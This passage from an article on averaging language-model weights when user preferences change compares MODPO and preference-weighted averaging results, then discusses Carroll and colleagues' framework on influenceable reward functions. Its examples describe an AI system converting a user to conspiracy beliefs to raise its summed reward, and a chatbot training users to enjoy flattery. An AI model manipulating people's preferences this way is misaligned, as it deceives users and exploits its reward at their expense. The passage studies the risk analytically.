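Kim and Lee's experiments make averaging look even better. The table shows average scores on their five benchmarks. MODPO is a version of DPO that trains a model for a chosen balance between several objectives.

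| Model | DPO on all the data | MODPO | Plain average of four specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.1 | 39.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3 | 42.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.9 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

However, the specialised models were trained on selected examples that clearly illustrated one value, and their training gave more weight to clear-cut judgements. When Kim and Lee replaced the four 7B models with one model trained on the same selected data, it scored 46.0, almost the same as the average. The better data may explain most of the lead.

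Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether averaging models gives the balance a developer asked for. They used MODPO to train a 7B model at several balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, then tried to reach five new balances without further training. One method averaged the two nearest models equally, and the others picked the nearest model from a larger or smaller set. The table shows how far the results were from models trained directly for each balance, in points on two automatic scores. It leaves out the middle balance, which the smaller set already contained.

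| Method | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two nearest models | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |

Averaging came closest overall, but it was far off on helpfulness when the target put 90% of the weight on helpfulness. In five of ten comparisons, the averaged model's score did not differ detectably from the directly trained model's. Each model came from a single run, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. The test was also fairly easy because the models being averaged had been trained for neighbouring balances, whereas a reversal of preferences puts the old and new models at opposite ends of the range.

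### Letting current choices set the shares

A developer could also let people's current choices decide how much each set of weights counts. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, started with models that were each trained to do well on one measure of quality. They showed pairs of answers to a simulated user, estimated from the choices how important each measure was to the user, and used the estimates to set each model's share of the mix. Without any choices, the method gives every model an equal share.

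After 100 choices, the simulated users preferred their own averaged model to an equal average in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. When Shen and colleagues changed what the users cared about, the resulting models changed accordingly. This is the closest any existing experiment comes to testing averaging when preferences change. If people stop caring about a quality, that quality's model gets less weight in the average, without any retraining.

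But each model in the collection represents a single quality. An old checkpoint contains both skills and preferences, so giving it a single share brings back the two-weight problem. Rame and colleagues suggest that their averages could adapt to changing preferences and take in new opinions without forgetting old behaviour, but they did not test this over time.

No published study appears to test weight averaging directly under preference drift. Such a test would train a model on one set of preferences, reverse some of them, train it again, and average the old and new checkpoints at several values of α. It would score each average on current preferences and on skills that should not have changed. A fair test would also compare averaging with using a lower learning rate and with replaying skill examples without the outdated judgements.

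### Whose preferences should count?

So far, we have assumed that when people change their minds, their latest preference is the right one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she asks it to forget that and order some, so the assistant can honor her earlier request only by refusing her current one.

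The question is harder when the system itself can change what people want. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings total zero after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps will convert him.

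Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. They compare eight possible goals for the system.

| Goal | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
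| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have held without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, ignoring later effects | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
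| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All of them: none may rate the result below doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

They conclude that each of these goals either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They compare standard RLHF to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between privileged and initial reward. NS-DPO treats present preferences as correct, but those preferences are in the past by the time people use the finished model.

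Averaging old and new weights matches none of the eight. At best it gives a fixed blend of earlier and later preferences, which Keswani and colleagues list among the possible answers to what AI should follow. They think the answer depends on why people's preferences changed. There is more reason to follow a change that came from thinking harder about a question than one that came from being tired.

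### A brake on error, and on progress

One argument for keeping some of the old weights is that new judgements may be wrong. A simple calculation shows how much protection this justifies. Treat a preference as a single number, and suppose that the old and new training each estimate it with a random error of typical size s. If the preference has really moved by D in between, the average that is closest to the current preference, in expected squared error, has

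α = (D² + s²)/(D² + 2s²)

If nothing has changed, α is 0.5, because the old and new weights are equally good measurements and should count equally. If the preference has moved by twice the typical error, α is 0.83, and the old weights should make up only a sixth of the average. But D is unknown, and the same α applies to every preference in the model, whether it has moved a lot or not at all.

The other argument for counting the old weights is that the model may have manipulated its users' preferences. If a chatbot has taught its users to enjoy flattery, their new judgements will favour flattery, and training on those judgements will make the next version flatter more. A checkpoint from before this began is one of the few things that the users' new tastes have not affected. Averaging the new weights with that checkpoint limits how far one update can move the model and leaves time for someone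 to notice the problem.

The case against is that averaging also slows or limits changes people have good reason to make. If the developer averages each time with the previous release and continues training from the result, an outdated preference soon disappears, as in the earlier example of repeated updates. But if the developer always averages with the original model at α = 0.5, and people's preference has moved from 0 to 1, the model stays at 0.5 however many years people keep asking for 1. Averaging has these effects whether the new preference is a moral improvement or a taste for flattery.

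Old weights may also reflect distorted preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' example, if Bob is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, serving those preferences will keep him one. Asking him again doesn't necessarily help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is.

A developer can use an old checkpoint as a safeguard without averaging it into the new model. People who have rarely used either version could compare answers from both without knowing which is which. If they dislike a change that regular users approve of, the developer has reason to investigate how those users came to want it.
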